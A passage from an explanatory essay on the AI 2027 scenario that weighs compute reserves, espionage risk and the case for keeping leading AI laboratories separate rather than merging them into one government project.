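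The other companies' chips are also a reserve. In August 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power, and adding its rivals' chips could raise that to 50%. If sabotage or a strike disabled OpenBrain, the government could build a second project with the rivals' 30%, which is three times China's total. The second project would start with worse models, though, because Kokotajlo and colleagues put the rivals three to nine months behind OpenBrain. DeepCent is two months behind by then, so America would have more chips than China but might have lost its lead.

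Keeping the companies separate also means that a spy at one doesn't automatically learn another's methods, and that a mistaken idea at one needn't spread to the rest. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's rivals are far less confident about its safety record than OpenBrain is. Once their leaders and staff join the project, they can raise these doubts inside it, but they no longer have a model of their own to compare with OpenBrain's.

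A government can merge laboratories later if the thief starts to catch up, but it would struggle to separate them again once their staff, code and weights were in one project. That favours starting with better security at every leading laboratory, tighter limits on rented chips and a larger share of the leader's own computing power for research.
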